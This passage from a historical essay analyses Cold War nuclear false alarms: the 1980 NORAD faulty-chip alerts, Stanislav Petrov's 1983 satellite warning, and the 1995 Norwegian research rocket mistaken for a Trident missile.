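A single stuck output on the suspect chip would explain most of the false numbers. The chip was a 74175, a common part that stores four binary digits. In the usual binary codes 0 and 2 differ by one digit, so one stuck output could turn a 0 into a 2 and produce 2, 200, 220 and 2,020. It would not produce the 9,000 missiles at Fort Ritchie on 28 May or the 6 at the Pentagon on 6 June, because turning a 0 into a 9 or a 6 takes two wrong binary digits. The chip may have failed in more than one way, but the official description of random 2s does not cover those cases.

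### Why officers did not believe it

Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that officers thought the data were false for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and officers at different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The strongest reason to reject the alarm was that the direct sensor feeds to SAC and the Pentagon showed no launch. The same boards displayed both these feeds and NORAD's computer output. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had therefore known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

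The numbers also came in the wrong order for a real attack, because satellites would have detected the missiles before any radar did. On 3 June, SAC's displays showed 200 SLBMs, which then vanished. Next came 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the northern radars, although no satellite had registered their launch. The 220 ICBMs shown at the Pentagon had supposedly already landed, which a phone call could disprove.

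NORAD was supposed to send every command post the same assessment, so when SAC showed 2,020 missiles and Fort Ritchie showed none, at least one of the messages had to be wrong. The disagreement was good evidence of a fault somewhere between NORAD's computer and the screens, even though agreement between the posts had meant little in November 1979.

The officers were partly lucky that the chip failed erratically. If it had kept writing the same 2 into every copy of the message, the command posts would have agreed, and a steady count of 200 SLBMs would have looked less absurd than numbers that came and went. Officers would then have had to rely almost entirely on the sensors, which showed no missiles.

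The sensors might have detected a launch if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. According to Wright, the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. If the tests were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one in any given half hour was roughly one in 300. A single test would not have looked like 200 missiles, but officers could no longer have said that the sensors had detected nothing. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, adds that officials might have been more nervous during a political crisis. These are reasonable worries about the next alarm, but the evidence against an attack on 3 June was overwhelming.

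### Why the alert lasted half an hour

In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo preparing Carter for questions about the alarms, Brown (1980) estimated that the command centers had recognised the false indication within two to three minutes. Yet the Pentagon convened its first conference at minute 14 and a more serious one at minute 24. A submarine-launched ballistic missile fired from 1,000 miles offshore at minute 0 would have landed about twelve minutes before the second conference.

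According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident", by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. This made some sense. For more than twenty minutes the posts had been looking at different numbers, and new ones kept appearing. In a formal call, all the participants could hear one authoritative answer from the NORAD commander at the same time. An officer who just announced that the alarm was over might also have worried about what to do if the missiles reappeared a minute later, as they had already done.

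But a threat assessment conference was a poor way to calm things down, because convening one triggered steps to protect forces. Pacific Command launched its command aircraft because the conference had met. If Budura's times are right, NORAD had already judged the information false by then, and the duty officer could have ended the incident on the lower-level call. The Pentagon ended the 6 June alarm on such a call, after the same fault produced similar numbers.

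A less generous explanation is that the officers kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the display. Their procedures covered how to respond to missiles on a screen, but apparently not what to do when the screen was obviously wrong for no known reason. Each new batch of numbers required another response, and the most natural one to an unresolved warning was to move up to the next conference. The people who wrote the procedures assumed that a Soviet attack could come at any moment, which made it much easier to add a precaution than to stop one.

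The search for a cause probably prolonged the alert as well. Hart and Goldwater write that the first conference continued while the four posts tried to find out where the data were coming from. Everyone on the call was already convinced that the data were wrong. They could reject the alarm without finding the source, but until they found it they could not stop the display from showing more missiles or be sure what it would show next.

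The checklist explanation seems to fit the evidence better than the senators' account, in which the duty officer upgraded the conference deliberately to close the incident. Brown told Carter only that the duty officer had upgraded the conference and asked NORAD for an assessment. He did not describe the upgrade as a way of ending the alarm. The officers the Senate interviewed may have described their intentions honestly, but they also had an obvious reason to make a confusing half hour sound orderly.

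The alarm of 6 June gives more support to the checklist explanation. NORAD formally rejected that alarm after three and a half minutes, and the Pentagon's conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing until minute 14, and SAC did not end its alert until minute 17. SAC seems to have waited for the false numbers to stop, even though the people responsible for judging the warning had already said it was false.

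Hart and Goldwater thought officers would badly need checklists in a real attack, when fear and pressure would make it hard to work out a response from scratch. But they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and they asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following procedures and using their own judgment.

Their main worry, however, was missing a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have handled real missiles that arrived after a burst of erroneous data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a real one. The risk of missing a real attack makes it difficult to write a better checklist. An instruction to disregard a display that has been behaving strangely would have shortened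 the alert on 3 June, but it would also help an enemy who could corrupt the display before attacking.

### What it cost not to know the cause

The officers could reject the alarm without knowing its cause, but NORAD's engineers needed to find the cause to prevent another. On 4 June the Pentagon described it as "as yet undetermined". Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the information on the display. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) replied that the systems were connected, but that the connection had apparently not made both behave in the same way. The Pentagon did not yet know what had triggered the information.

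NORAD meanwhile added a software trap, a program change meant to recognise the error and stop false data from going out. It did not work. Such a trap has to recognise a particular pattern, and its designers did not yet understand the fault, so they were guessing at what it would do next.

NORAD also put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error and isolate the faulty equipment. On the afternoon of 6 June, the error recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. Brown's memo to Carter the next day called this a recurrence but did not mention that NORAD had been trying to reproduce the error. Engineers had in effect run a diagnostic test on the live warning system, even though the November alarm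 seven months earlier had shown the danger of doing so.

According to the White House memo written that day, the information was almost identical to that of 3 June, but this time the commands handled the alarm without convening a threat assessment conference. GAO later listed such a conference for 6 June, which looks like an error, since Hart and Goldwater's list also omits it. The command aircraft at Andrews did not move. Officers still had no confirmed explanation, but they had seen this pattern before and had a telephone line open between the posts. This allowed NORAD to formally reject the alarm in three and a half minutes, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June.

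After the second alarm, NORAD switched from the suspect minicomputer to a backup computer with different hardware and software. This was a sensible way to deal with a fault that nobody fully understood. However, Brown told Carter that the backup would lack some of the displays NORAD used to assess an attack in detail, though it would provide those NORAD needed for its mission.

By mid-June a task force of computer experts had identified a chip as the most likely cause, though they were not completely certain. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had "been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside this. The National Security Archive notes that Brown's statement seems inconsistent with the Senate's account of reproducing the error on 6 June, and suggests that later attempts may have failed. That seems likely, because a component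 that fails intermittently may work normally when tested.

Investigators kept looking for a physical reason. They had found silver tarnish on the chip's pins, but four groups examined it and each concluded that it had not caused the malfunction: Texas Instruments, a private laboratory in Boulder, the Air Force Academy's chemists, and a team from Ford Aerospace and NORAD. The Ford team still concluded that the chip was responsible. Air Force technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected the errors they found, although nobody claimed that those errors had caused the alarms.

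A faulty chip very probably caused the errors. They all came through the same minicomputer, most of the numbers fit that kind of failure, and the sensors and main computer had behaved normally. But this is an inference from the pattern of errors, and nobody made the chip fail again on demand. Officers could not have waited for a proven explanation before rejecting the alarm, because there was still none in July.

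### The fixes

The changes that followed were extensive. The main ones, drawn from the Pentagon's fact sheet and from Hart and Goldwater, Budura and GAO, were these:

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| An open, secure telephone link between command posts, called "Voice Tell" | Officers can tell one another at once that a display is wrong. |
| A new format for line-test messages | The messages carry only the status of the line, with no spaces for numbers of missiles. |
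| Software that traces each message through its preparation | NORAD can check that the message going out matches the data that went in. |
| Error-checking codes | Receiving equipment can detect many kinds of corruption in a message. |
| A display and alarm for outgoing warnings | NORAD's staff can see what other posts are receiving, and an alarm sounds if a message reports attacking missiles. |
| Release by the NORAD commander | Warning messages no longer go out without the commander's approval. |
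| A new rule for SAC | Under most conditions, the duty officer compares NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. |

An error-checking code is a short number that the sending computer calculates from the contents of a message and attaches to it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The sending computer must calculate the code before the message passes through any equipment that might corrupt it. If the multiplexer had calculated the code after changing the zeros to 2s, the code would have matched the false numbers.

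Most of these changes would have been useful even if the engineers had blamed the wrong chip. With the new test format, stray 2s in a test message can no longer look like an attack, whatever puts them there. Replacing the 46-cent part would have dealt with only one way of producing them. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan criticised defense officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes for failures of organisation and design. This is partly unfair to the investigators of 1980, who also identified "faulty message design" and changed it. But it is a good criticism of the popular story that a 46-cent chip nearly started a nuclear war, since the chip could produce an attack warning only because somebody had decided to test the lines with blank attack warnings.

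Some officials thought the problem went well beyond the computers. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up a commission at once, and argued that the Joint Chiefs and SAC should not review the system alone. He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead the commission, partly to keep him from criticising the administration over the summer. Odom also wanted command systems that could survive a very large attack, so that a President could respond at a time of his choosing rather than "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Such systems would have made any false alarm less dangerous, even one with an unforeseen cause, but building them was a far larger project than repairing a multiplexer.

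The new SAC rule was the most important change to what people did during an alarm. Previously, the duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack. Those instructions left no room for judgment, so the engine starts of 3 and 6 June were not lapses of judgment. Budura describes the new rule more exactly, saying that SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning, or until direct sensor data supported it.

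The government was slow to admit that the old practice had been optional. In the memo that prepared Carter for questions, Brown argued that SAC had to raise the bombers' alert status on any warning, however unlikely. Some armed bombers had been in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s, but now they all waited on the ground, and the crews needed every available minute to escape. But the Joint Chiefs' staff was already tightening the procedures. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report of 14 June, the staff sent the commands a message clarifying the new interim rules on 12 June and held a conference call the next day to make sure everyone understood them. If SAC could usually spare the time to compare two displays, starting the engines immediately was not quite as necessary as Brown described.

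Comparing side-by-side displays takes seconds, so the bombers lose little time if the attack is real. It also uses the evidence that persuaded officers on 3 June. But SAC had no direct feed from the northern radars. For a warning attributed to those radars, such as the 2,020 ICBMs, SAC staff could check the satellite feed for a launch but had to ask NORAD what the radars had detected. The comparison also could not expose an error in the satellites themselves.

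## Doubting an alarm with no second sensor: Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

In 1979 and 1980, American officers rejected false alarms because working sensors had detected no missiles. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported missiles rising from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, could not check the report against radar, because Soviet radars could not have detected real missiles for several more minutes.

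Petrov had no measurement yet that contradicted the warning, and he doubted it largely because the attack it reported seemed unlikely. An officer can ask, in seconds and without equipment, whether the enemy would attack today, from that base, with that many missiles. But the answer depends on a belief about how the enemy would behave, which may be wrong.

### The Oko satellites

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, a secret site about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow that controlled a group of satellites called Oko, or "eye". Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership at most 15 minutes of warning. The satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

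Computers on the ground processed the satellite data and determined whether a launch had occurred. Operators could also watch a picture from the satellite, but the computer's reading was the official basis for a warning. According to Podvig's 2022 essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the designers were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people.

The satellites had a poor record. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and these charges destroyed 11 of the first 31 satellites before the designers removed them in 1983. The military nevertheless put the system on combat duty in 1982. Seven satellites were working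 in September 1983. Of the two launched earlier that year, one had failed to reach its working orbit in July and the other had blown up in August when its charge went off.

The alarm also came at a bad time politically. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders expected these to cut their warning time to a few minutes. Since 1981 the KGB had been running an operation called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Chatham House argues in a case study of the incident that these fears made a warning more believable than it would have been at other times.

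### The night of 26 September

Almost everything known about the night comes from interviews Petrov gave many years later. The fullest account is in *The Dead Hand* by David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who interviewed Petrov. Podvig considers it the best description and sees no reason to doubt Petrov's story.

*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) summarises Hoffman's version, in which the first hours of a 12-hour shift were quiet. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red on a panel across the room. The computer reported one missile. It rated the detection's reliability as the highest possible, according to the BBC's thirtieth-anniversary interview, *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov sat still for a few seconds, staring at the screen. A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth.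 The warning then changed from a launch to a missile attack.

About 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked toward Petrov's post on a mezzanine above the control room, according to a profile in the Sun Journal. He shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. He later told the Associated Press that the team had been close to panic (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

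Petrov spent about five minutes with a telephone in one hand and the intercom in the other, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The people watching the satellite picture saw no missiles. Petrov then told the duty officer at a higher headquarters that the system had malfunctioned and the alarm was false.

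After that, Petrov could only wait for the radars or for explosions. He told the BBC that 23 minutes later nothing had happened, and that he would have known by then if the attack had been real.

Petrov called headquarters about the alarm, though retellings often say he kept it from his superiors. He describes the call in a BBC interview, but the BBC's own introduction says he decided not to report the alarm, and PBS says he refused to pass it to his superiors. They probably had it already. Podvig writes that the computer automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, and that it apparently went all the way to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues also thought this possible, because Petrov recalled the General Staff calling him for more information. So Petrov was probably telling officers who already had the warning that he did not believe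 it.

### How sunlight could look like five launches

An American warning satellite looks down on the Earth and has to pick out a rocket's heat against sunlit clouds, land and sea. The Oko satellites avoided much of this clutter by looking sideways. Each followed an elongated orbit that took it high above northern Europe. From there it could see the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile soon appeared against black space.

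Forden and colleagues describe a second advantage of the sideways view. The water vapour and carbon dioxide in hot missile exhaust give off infrared light strongly at certain wavelengths, and the same gases in cold air absorb sunlight at those wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from low clouds at the edge of the Earth passes through so much air that very little of this light should reach the satellite. The air also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres at one likely wavelength, or 30 to 40 at another. The designers accepted missing roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in return for fewer false alarms.

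On 26 September the arrangement seems to have failed in an unusual way. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the positions of the satellite and the sun at the moment the siren sounded. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have met the sun.

They suggest that scattered clouds lay high above Malmstrom, with too little air above them to absorb much of the reflected light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a small part reaches any one place. But near the equinox, with the sun, missile field and satellite lined up, the clouds could have acted like mirrors and sent a much brighter beam straight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another.

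This is a reconstruction, and the part about the clouds is an admitted guess. It cites no weather record for Montana, and nobody has published the satellite's data from that night. But Soviet investigators also seem to have blamed sunlight in some form. According to Podvig, who relies on a memoir by Petrov's commander, Colonel General Yury Votintsev, a commission found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Sunlight therefore very likely caused the false alarm, and mirror-like reflection off clouds over one base is a plausible explanation of how.

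The reconstruction does not establish what the other satellites were doing. The Soviet designers had planned overlapping orbits so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind every satellite covering the same area. With seven satellites working, more than one could observe the missile fields for most of the day. Perhaps Cosmos 1382 was alone at that hour, or perhaps the computer raised the alarm even though another satellite had detected nothing. Chatham House gives a third version, in which Petrov checked other satellites and their readings matched the warning. This version is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, because a satellite at a different angle should not have caught the same reflections. It may be a garbled memory of the repeated warnings from a single satellite.

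### Would an attacker send only five missiles?

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The training at Serpukhov-15 had taught him to expect hundreds. According to Chatham House, Petrov also thought it odd that all five came from one base.

This is a good argument against an all-out American attack. The main military reason to strike first would have been to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and five ICBMs could have destroyed only a tiny fraction of them, leaving the rest to retaliate. The pace also didn't fit a planned mass attack, which should have filled the display within a minute or two. Petrov's count rose one missile at a time and stopped at five.

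The argument is weaker against a small strike meant to disable the Soviet command. If a few warheads could kill the leaders and cut their communications, the surviving Soviet missiles might never receive an order to launch. Soviet leaders took this possibility very seriously. Blair (2014) describes them digging deep bunkers and building a "dead hand" system to retaliate if they were killed. An attacker could also use a few missiles to blind the Soviet radars before sending hundreds more. *Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) shows how a single one-megaton explosion 1,350 kilometres up could black out a large area of radar coverage.

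However, five ICBMs from Montana would have been a poor way to do either. They would have taken about half an hour to arrive and would have risen in view of satellites built to watch that missile field. Missiles from a submarine close to the Soviet coast would have reached Moscow much sooner. The Pershing IIs, which Soviet leaders most associated with a sudden strike on their command, had not yet arrived in Germany.

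Petrov's argument is also weaker because the Oko satellites watched only the land-based missile fields. Soviet planners had deliberately left the oceans out. "Only five missiles" therefore meant five from American soil, and he could not tell from the satellites whether submarines were firing as well.

An argument about how people start wars also does not apply to an accidental or unauthorised launch, which might look roughly like a handful of missiles from one base. If a technical fault or a rogue crew had fired five missiles, Petrov's report would have been wrong, with terrible results where they landed, but the launch might not have led to a larger war. Podvig, citing an interview with Gennady Khromov on the history of the Soviet strategic forces, writes that the leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would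 have considered it an accident.

The argument also worked only because the false attack happened to be small. Geoffrey Forden, in the account published by PBS, points out that sunlight on clouds might have produced hundreds of false launches instead of five. Petrov had learned to expect a real American attack to look like that, so the same belief that helped him reject five missiles would have made a false alarm showing hundreds more convincing.

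### Was the system too new to trust?

Petrov also distrusted the satellites because the military had rushed them into service. He knew them well. TIME reported after his death that he had helped design and install the facility, and Chatham House reported that he had been debugging its main computer for several weeks.

Petrov had good reason to distrust the system given its history, but not all of its failures made a false alarm more likely. A satellite that stops working or drifts out of position will miss real launches rather than report false ones. The software problems were more relevant, since the software determined what counted as a missile. Podvig also writes that false alarms were known to happen and that operators widely regarded the system as unreliable.

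General distrust of the satellites could not help Petrov distinguish a false alarm from a real one, because it applied equally to both. If he had relied on it alone, he would have had to reject every warning they produced, which would have made them useless. He needed something about this alarm that made a fault more likely than an attack.

Petrov knew enough about the computer to be suspicious of the alarm's high reliability rating, which might have reassured an ordinary operator. He told the BBC that a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer accepted it, and that he doubted a real target could have passed all of them under the conditions that night. According to Chatham House, the display showed a "3", the highest level of reliability, which the system should not have been able to give in those conditions.

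This was a better reason than general distrust, though it is hard to judge without knowing what the checks were. If all 28 examined the signal from one sensor, they were not independent pieces of evidence, and a reflection that looked enough like a rocket's exhaust could have passed every one. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but that did not rule out sunlight, because the equipment could have been working as intended on a signal its designers had not foreseen.

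### What the missing evidence was worth

Ground radars could not have corroborated even a real launch within the first few minutes. Yet many accounts say that Petrov rejected the alarm because radar had not confirmed it. RFE/RL, for example, says that the ground radars were failing to corroborate the launches even minutes later. The table shows what each instrument could have contributed.

| Instrument | When it could detect an ICBM launched from Montana | What it detected |
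|---|---|---|
| Infrared sensor on an Oko satellite, read by computer | After about a minute | Five launches |
| Satellite picture, watched by operators | After about a minute | No visible missiles |
| Over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere | Almost immediately, in theory | No useful evidence, because these radars never worked as planned |
| Early-warning radars around the Soviet Union | After about 15 minutes | Nothing |

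Petrov made his judgment in less than five minutes, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). A blank radar screen was almost worthless as evidence against an attack at that point, and it became strong evidence only about ten minutes later. Petrov knew this, and according to the Associated Press interview, the radars detected missiles only well after a launch. He may have meant that he was unwilling to confirm an attack on satellite data alone. That is a sensible reason to wait, but not a reason to think the alarm was false.

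The satellite picture was the closest thing Petrov had to a measurement contradicting the alarm. He told the BBC that "satellite radar operators" had registered no missiles. These were probably the people watching the picture, since radar could not have detected missiles so early. They were only a support service, and the rules required Petrov to rely on the computer.

The value of the operators' report depends on how clearly they could see. In Podvig's account, the visual check did not confirm the launches, which suggests that the operators looked at the right place and saw no rocket plume. Chatham House says instead that poor weather prevented them from checking. A clear image would probably have been Petrov's best evidence, but one spoiled by clouds or light would have told him almost nothing. Even a clear image would not have been fully independent evidence, because it came from another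 telescope on the same satellite.

### A decision at even odds

Petrov put his odds of being right at 50-50 in interviews with both the BBC and the Associated Press, and he told the BBC that he had never been absolutely sure the alarm was false.

People have usually explained Petrov's decision by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If he dismissed a real attack, radar would reveal the mistake in about ten minutes, but if he reported a false alarm as real, he might help start a nuclear war. By this reasoning, an officer who thought a real attack and a false alarm equally likely should report a false alarm. In a film about the incident, Petrov's character talks about not wanting to be responsible for a nuclear war.

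But Petrov rejected this account. He told the Associated Press that he "didn't have time to think" about whether he would start a world war, and that he was only deciding whether the computer's information was reliable. Yet the BBC quotes him as saying he knew nobody would be able to correct his mistake. Thirty years later, Petrov may not have been able to separate what he thought during those minutes from what he had thought about them since. For the same reason, "50-50" probably means he was very unsure, not that he had estimated a probability.

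Petrov told headquarters that the alarm was false, although he thought it was as likely to be true as false. The officers there might reasonably have thought that he had found a fault, when he only suspected one. His firm report probably helped to calm things down, but it would have misled them if the missiles had been real.

### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular version, only Petrov's decision kept a computer error from causing a Soviet nuclear launch. The BBC says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate and that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain. *Stanislav Petrov*, a profile by the National Park Service, which runs a former American missile site, says more cautiously that people credit him with preventing one.

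Blair made the most serious case that the danger was real. In a television interview quoted in Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, he said that the whole Soviet system "was geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it". His main evidence was the Korean airliner, which he thought showed how nervous and accident-prone the country had become. In 2014 he also wrote that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, using both satellites and radars. On this view, a warning in September 1983 could have set off a launch before anyone found the mistake.

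The shooting down of the airliner is good evidence that Soviet officers could make a lethal mistake under pressure. According to Chatham House, the pilot who followed it reported flashing lights, which should have suggested a civilian aircraft, but was still ordered to fire. However, deciding to fire on one aircraft was far less momentous than deciding to start a nuclear war, and it followed a different procedure.

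Podvig replies that the warning had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces before it reached the General Staff, and only the General Staff could involve the political leaders. Petrov was an operator at the bottom of this chain and could neither order a launch nor veto one. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have "pressed the button". He is certain that somebody higher up would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if nobody had, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, which was not an order to launch, and waited for nuclear explosions.

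Other Russian officials played down the danger on different grounds. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars. In 2006, when Petrov received an award at the United Nations, Russia's mission there said that a nuclear response required confirmation from several systems. The mission had an obvious interest in making the system look safe. Waiting for radar is a much weaker safeguard than waiting for explosions, but either rule would have prevented a launch in this case, since the radars had nothing to detect.

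Earlier Soviet false alarms support Podvig's view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official, and did not tell headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators were using data about an American missile for calibration, and a computer classified the data as a real attack. Neither alarm started the retaliation procedure.

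In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. These cases suggest that Soviet officers often doubted their machines. They are weaker evidence about the autumn of 1983, when Soviet leaders were much more afraid of an American attack.

Blair and Podvig also differ over the dead hand, which Blair describes as an apparatus that automated retaliation. Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that documents show it never had enough support and never came into use. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. In any case, the system needed evidence of nuclear explosions, so reflected sunlight alone could not have triggered it.

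Petrov thought it mattered who was on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, whom the army had taught to give and obey orders, would have reported an attack. According to Chatham House, he was there that night only because he was filling in for a sick colleague. If a colleague had confirmed the alarm, the officers above would have had the same satellite data, but with a subordinate's judgment that the attack was real, and about ten minutes to wait before the radars could show whether missiles were coming.

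They might have used those minutes to wake the leaders and hold an emergency call, and the leaders might have issued the preliminary command. Podvig writes that the threshold for this was not very high. Chatham House likewise treats the preliminary command as the step Petrov's report may have prevented. Issuing it would have been dangerous in September 1983, particularly if the United States had detected Soviet forces preparing to fire and reacted. But a nuclear war would have required several more mistakes.

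Podvig's account is more convincing than Blair's because it describes how an order would have moved through the system, while Blair relied mainly on the mood of the country and a general description of Soviet policy. But nobody has published records from the General Staff for that night, so historians do not know whether the officers there took the alarm seriously, whether anyone told Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, or what Petrov's superiors thought before he called. The date is also slightly uncertain, because one semi-official Russian history puts the episode in July 1983, probably by mistake.

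Frightened leaders could still have departed from procedure and launched on warning. Podvig called a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely" in 2025, but in the 2022 essay he conceded that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. Petrov didn't know either, and Podvig praises his courage in contradicting the computer.

### The investigation and the changes to the satellites

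The alarm was serious enough for the military to set up a high-level commission, which reported to the minister of defence. After the commission blamed the software, the minister had what the semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

Senior officers also questioned Petrov and, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, reprimanded him for not keeping notes in the logbook during the alarm. This seems petty, since he was holding a telephone and an intercom at the time. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. In a 2004 interview with the Moscow News, quoted by Chatham House, he said that if the army had decorated him, others would have had to take the blame, above all the famous scientists who had built the system at enormous cost. The National Park Service says he was passed over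 for promotion, moved to another post and retired early.

Petrov kept quiet about the alarm for ten years. Votintsev, who had not supported him at the time, made the story public in his memoirs after the Soviet Union collapsed. The secrecy made it harder for anyone outside a small group to learn from the mistake.

The Soviet Union made its main change to the satellites in 1984, when it put an Oko satellite into geostationary orbit, above a fixed point on the equator. From over the Atlantic, it could watch the American missile fields all day. It viewed them at the same shallow angle as the other satellites but from a different direction, so a cloud that reflected sunlight into one of those satellites would probably not reflect it into the new one. The designers also changed the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections.

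Forden and colleagues treat the new satellite as support for their sunlight explanation, but the support is fairly weak because the project predated the false alarm. According to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union had registered the satellite's position in 1981, two years before the alarm, and had originally planned to start using it in 1982. The satellite was also a useful backup because it could keep watch if several of the others failed. The false alarm may still have made the project more urgent.

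The additional view would have given an officer in Petrov's position a better basis for judgment than a theory about American strategy. But the new satellite had the same basic design as the old ones, so a design fault could have affected both. Only the radars, a second kind of sensor, could check the alarm using different physics.

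## Learning by waiting: the Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian early-warning radars detected a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway. It was carrying scientific instruments toward the Arctic Ocean, but for several minutes Russian officers could not rule out that it was an American nuclear missile.

In 1979, 1980 and 1983 there had been no missiles, so people could reject the alarms by working out that a machine was wrong. In 1995 the radars correctly detected a rocket, but people and software misidentified it. Higgins reported in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, an article in The Independent nine days after the launch, that Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the Russian General Staff, had boasted that three tracking stations followed the rocket. Agreement among three radars is excellent evidence that a rocket exists, but it does not reveal what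 is in the nose cone, so more radars would not have corrected the error.

### The rocket and its flight

The Black Brant XII was a sounding rocket, which carries instruments to high altitude and falls back without going into orbit. It had four stages, stood 21 metres tall and weighed about six tons. The Andøya range in northern Norway had launched 606 research rockets before it, all smaller.

The rocket was launched to study a fountain of electrically charged gas that shoots thousands of miles into space from the sunlit side of the upper atmosphere, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*. It left Andøya at 06:24 Greenwich time and flew north over the Svalbard archipelago, reaching a height of nearly 1,500 kilometres. The whole flight lasted 23 minutes according to Higgins, and 24 according to Smithsonian Magazine.

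According to most accounts, the rocket landed near Spitsbergen, Svalbard's main island. Norway had predicted an impact point much farther north, about 1,800 kilometres from the range and less than 500 from the North Pole. Either way, the rocket was flying away from Moscow.

### Why it could pass for a Trident

Forden and colleagues compared NASA's tracking data for the Black Brant with the flight of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, and found several unlucky resemblances. The research rocket dropped its first two stages too low for Russian radar to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried the empty casing up into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. By then the fourth stage was at a height and speed typical of a Trident with its second stage burning.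 The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the point where a Trident would.

Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this pattern. They are inferring this, since nobody outside Russia has seen the software, but the comparison of flight paths is solid. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, said soon afterwards that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight. He added that on a different path this rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, so a rocket with that range could easily have reached it.

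Forden and colleagues suggest that what looked like a single Trident flying the wrong way worried the Russians because they feared an attempt to blind their radars. The rocket's path crossed the route that ICBMs would take from the main American missile fields to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off several warheads high above the Earth, and the explosions would have hidden the missiles coming behind them. Western officials later mentioned a related fear, that a high-altitude explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse and disable the Russian command system.

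There is little evidence that anyone had either fear in mind that morning. Russian military newspapers described the radar-blinding scenario in 2014, but by then Western analysts had been writing about it for years. The scenario is a reasonable explanation of why a missile heading for the Pole might still have alarmed an officer who knew the attack plans.

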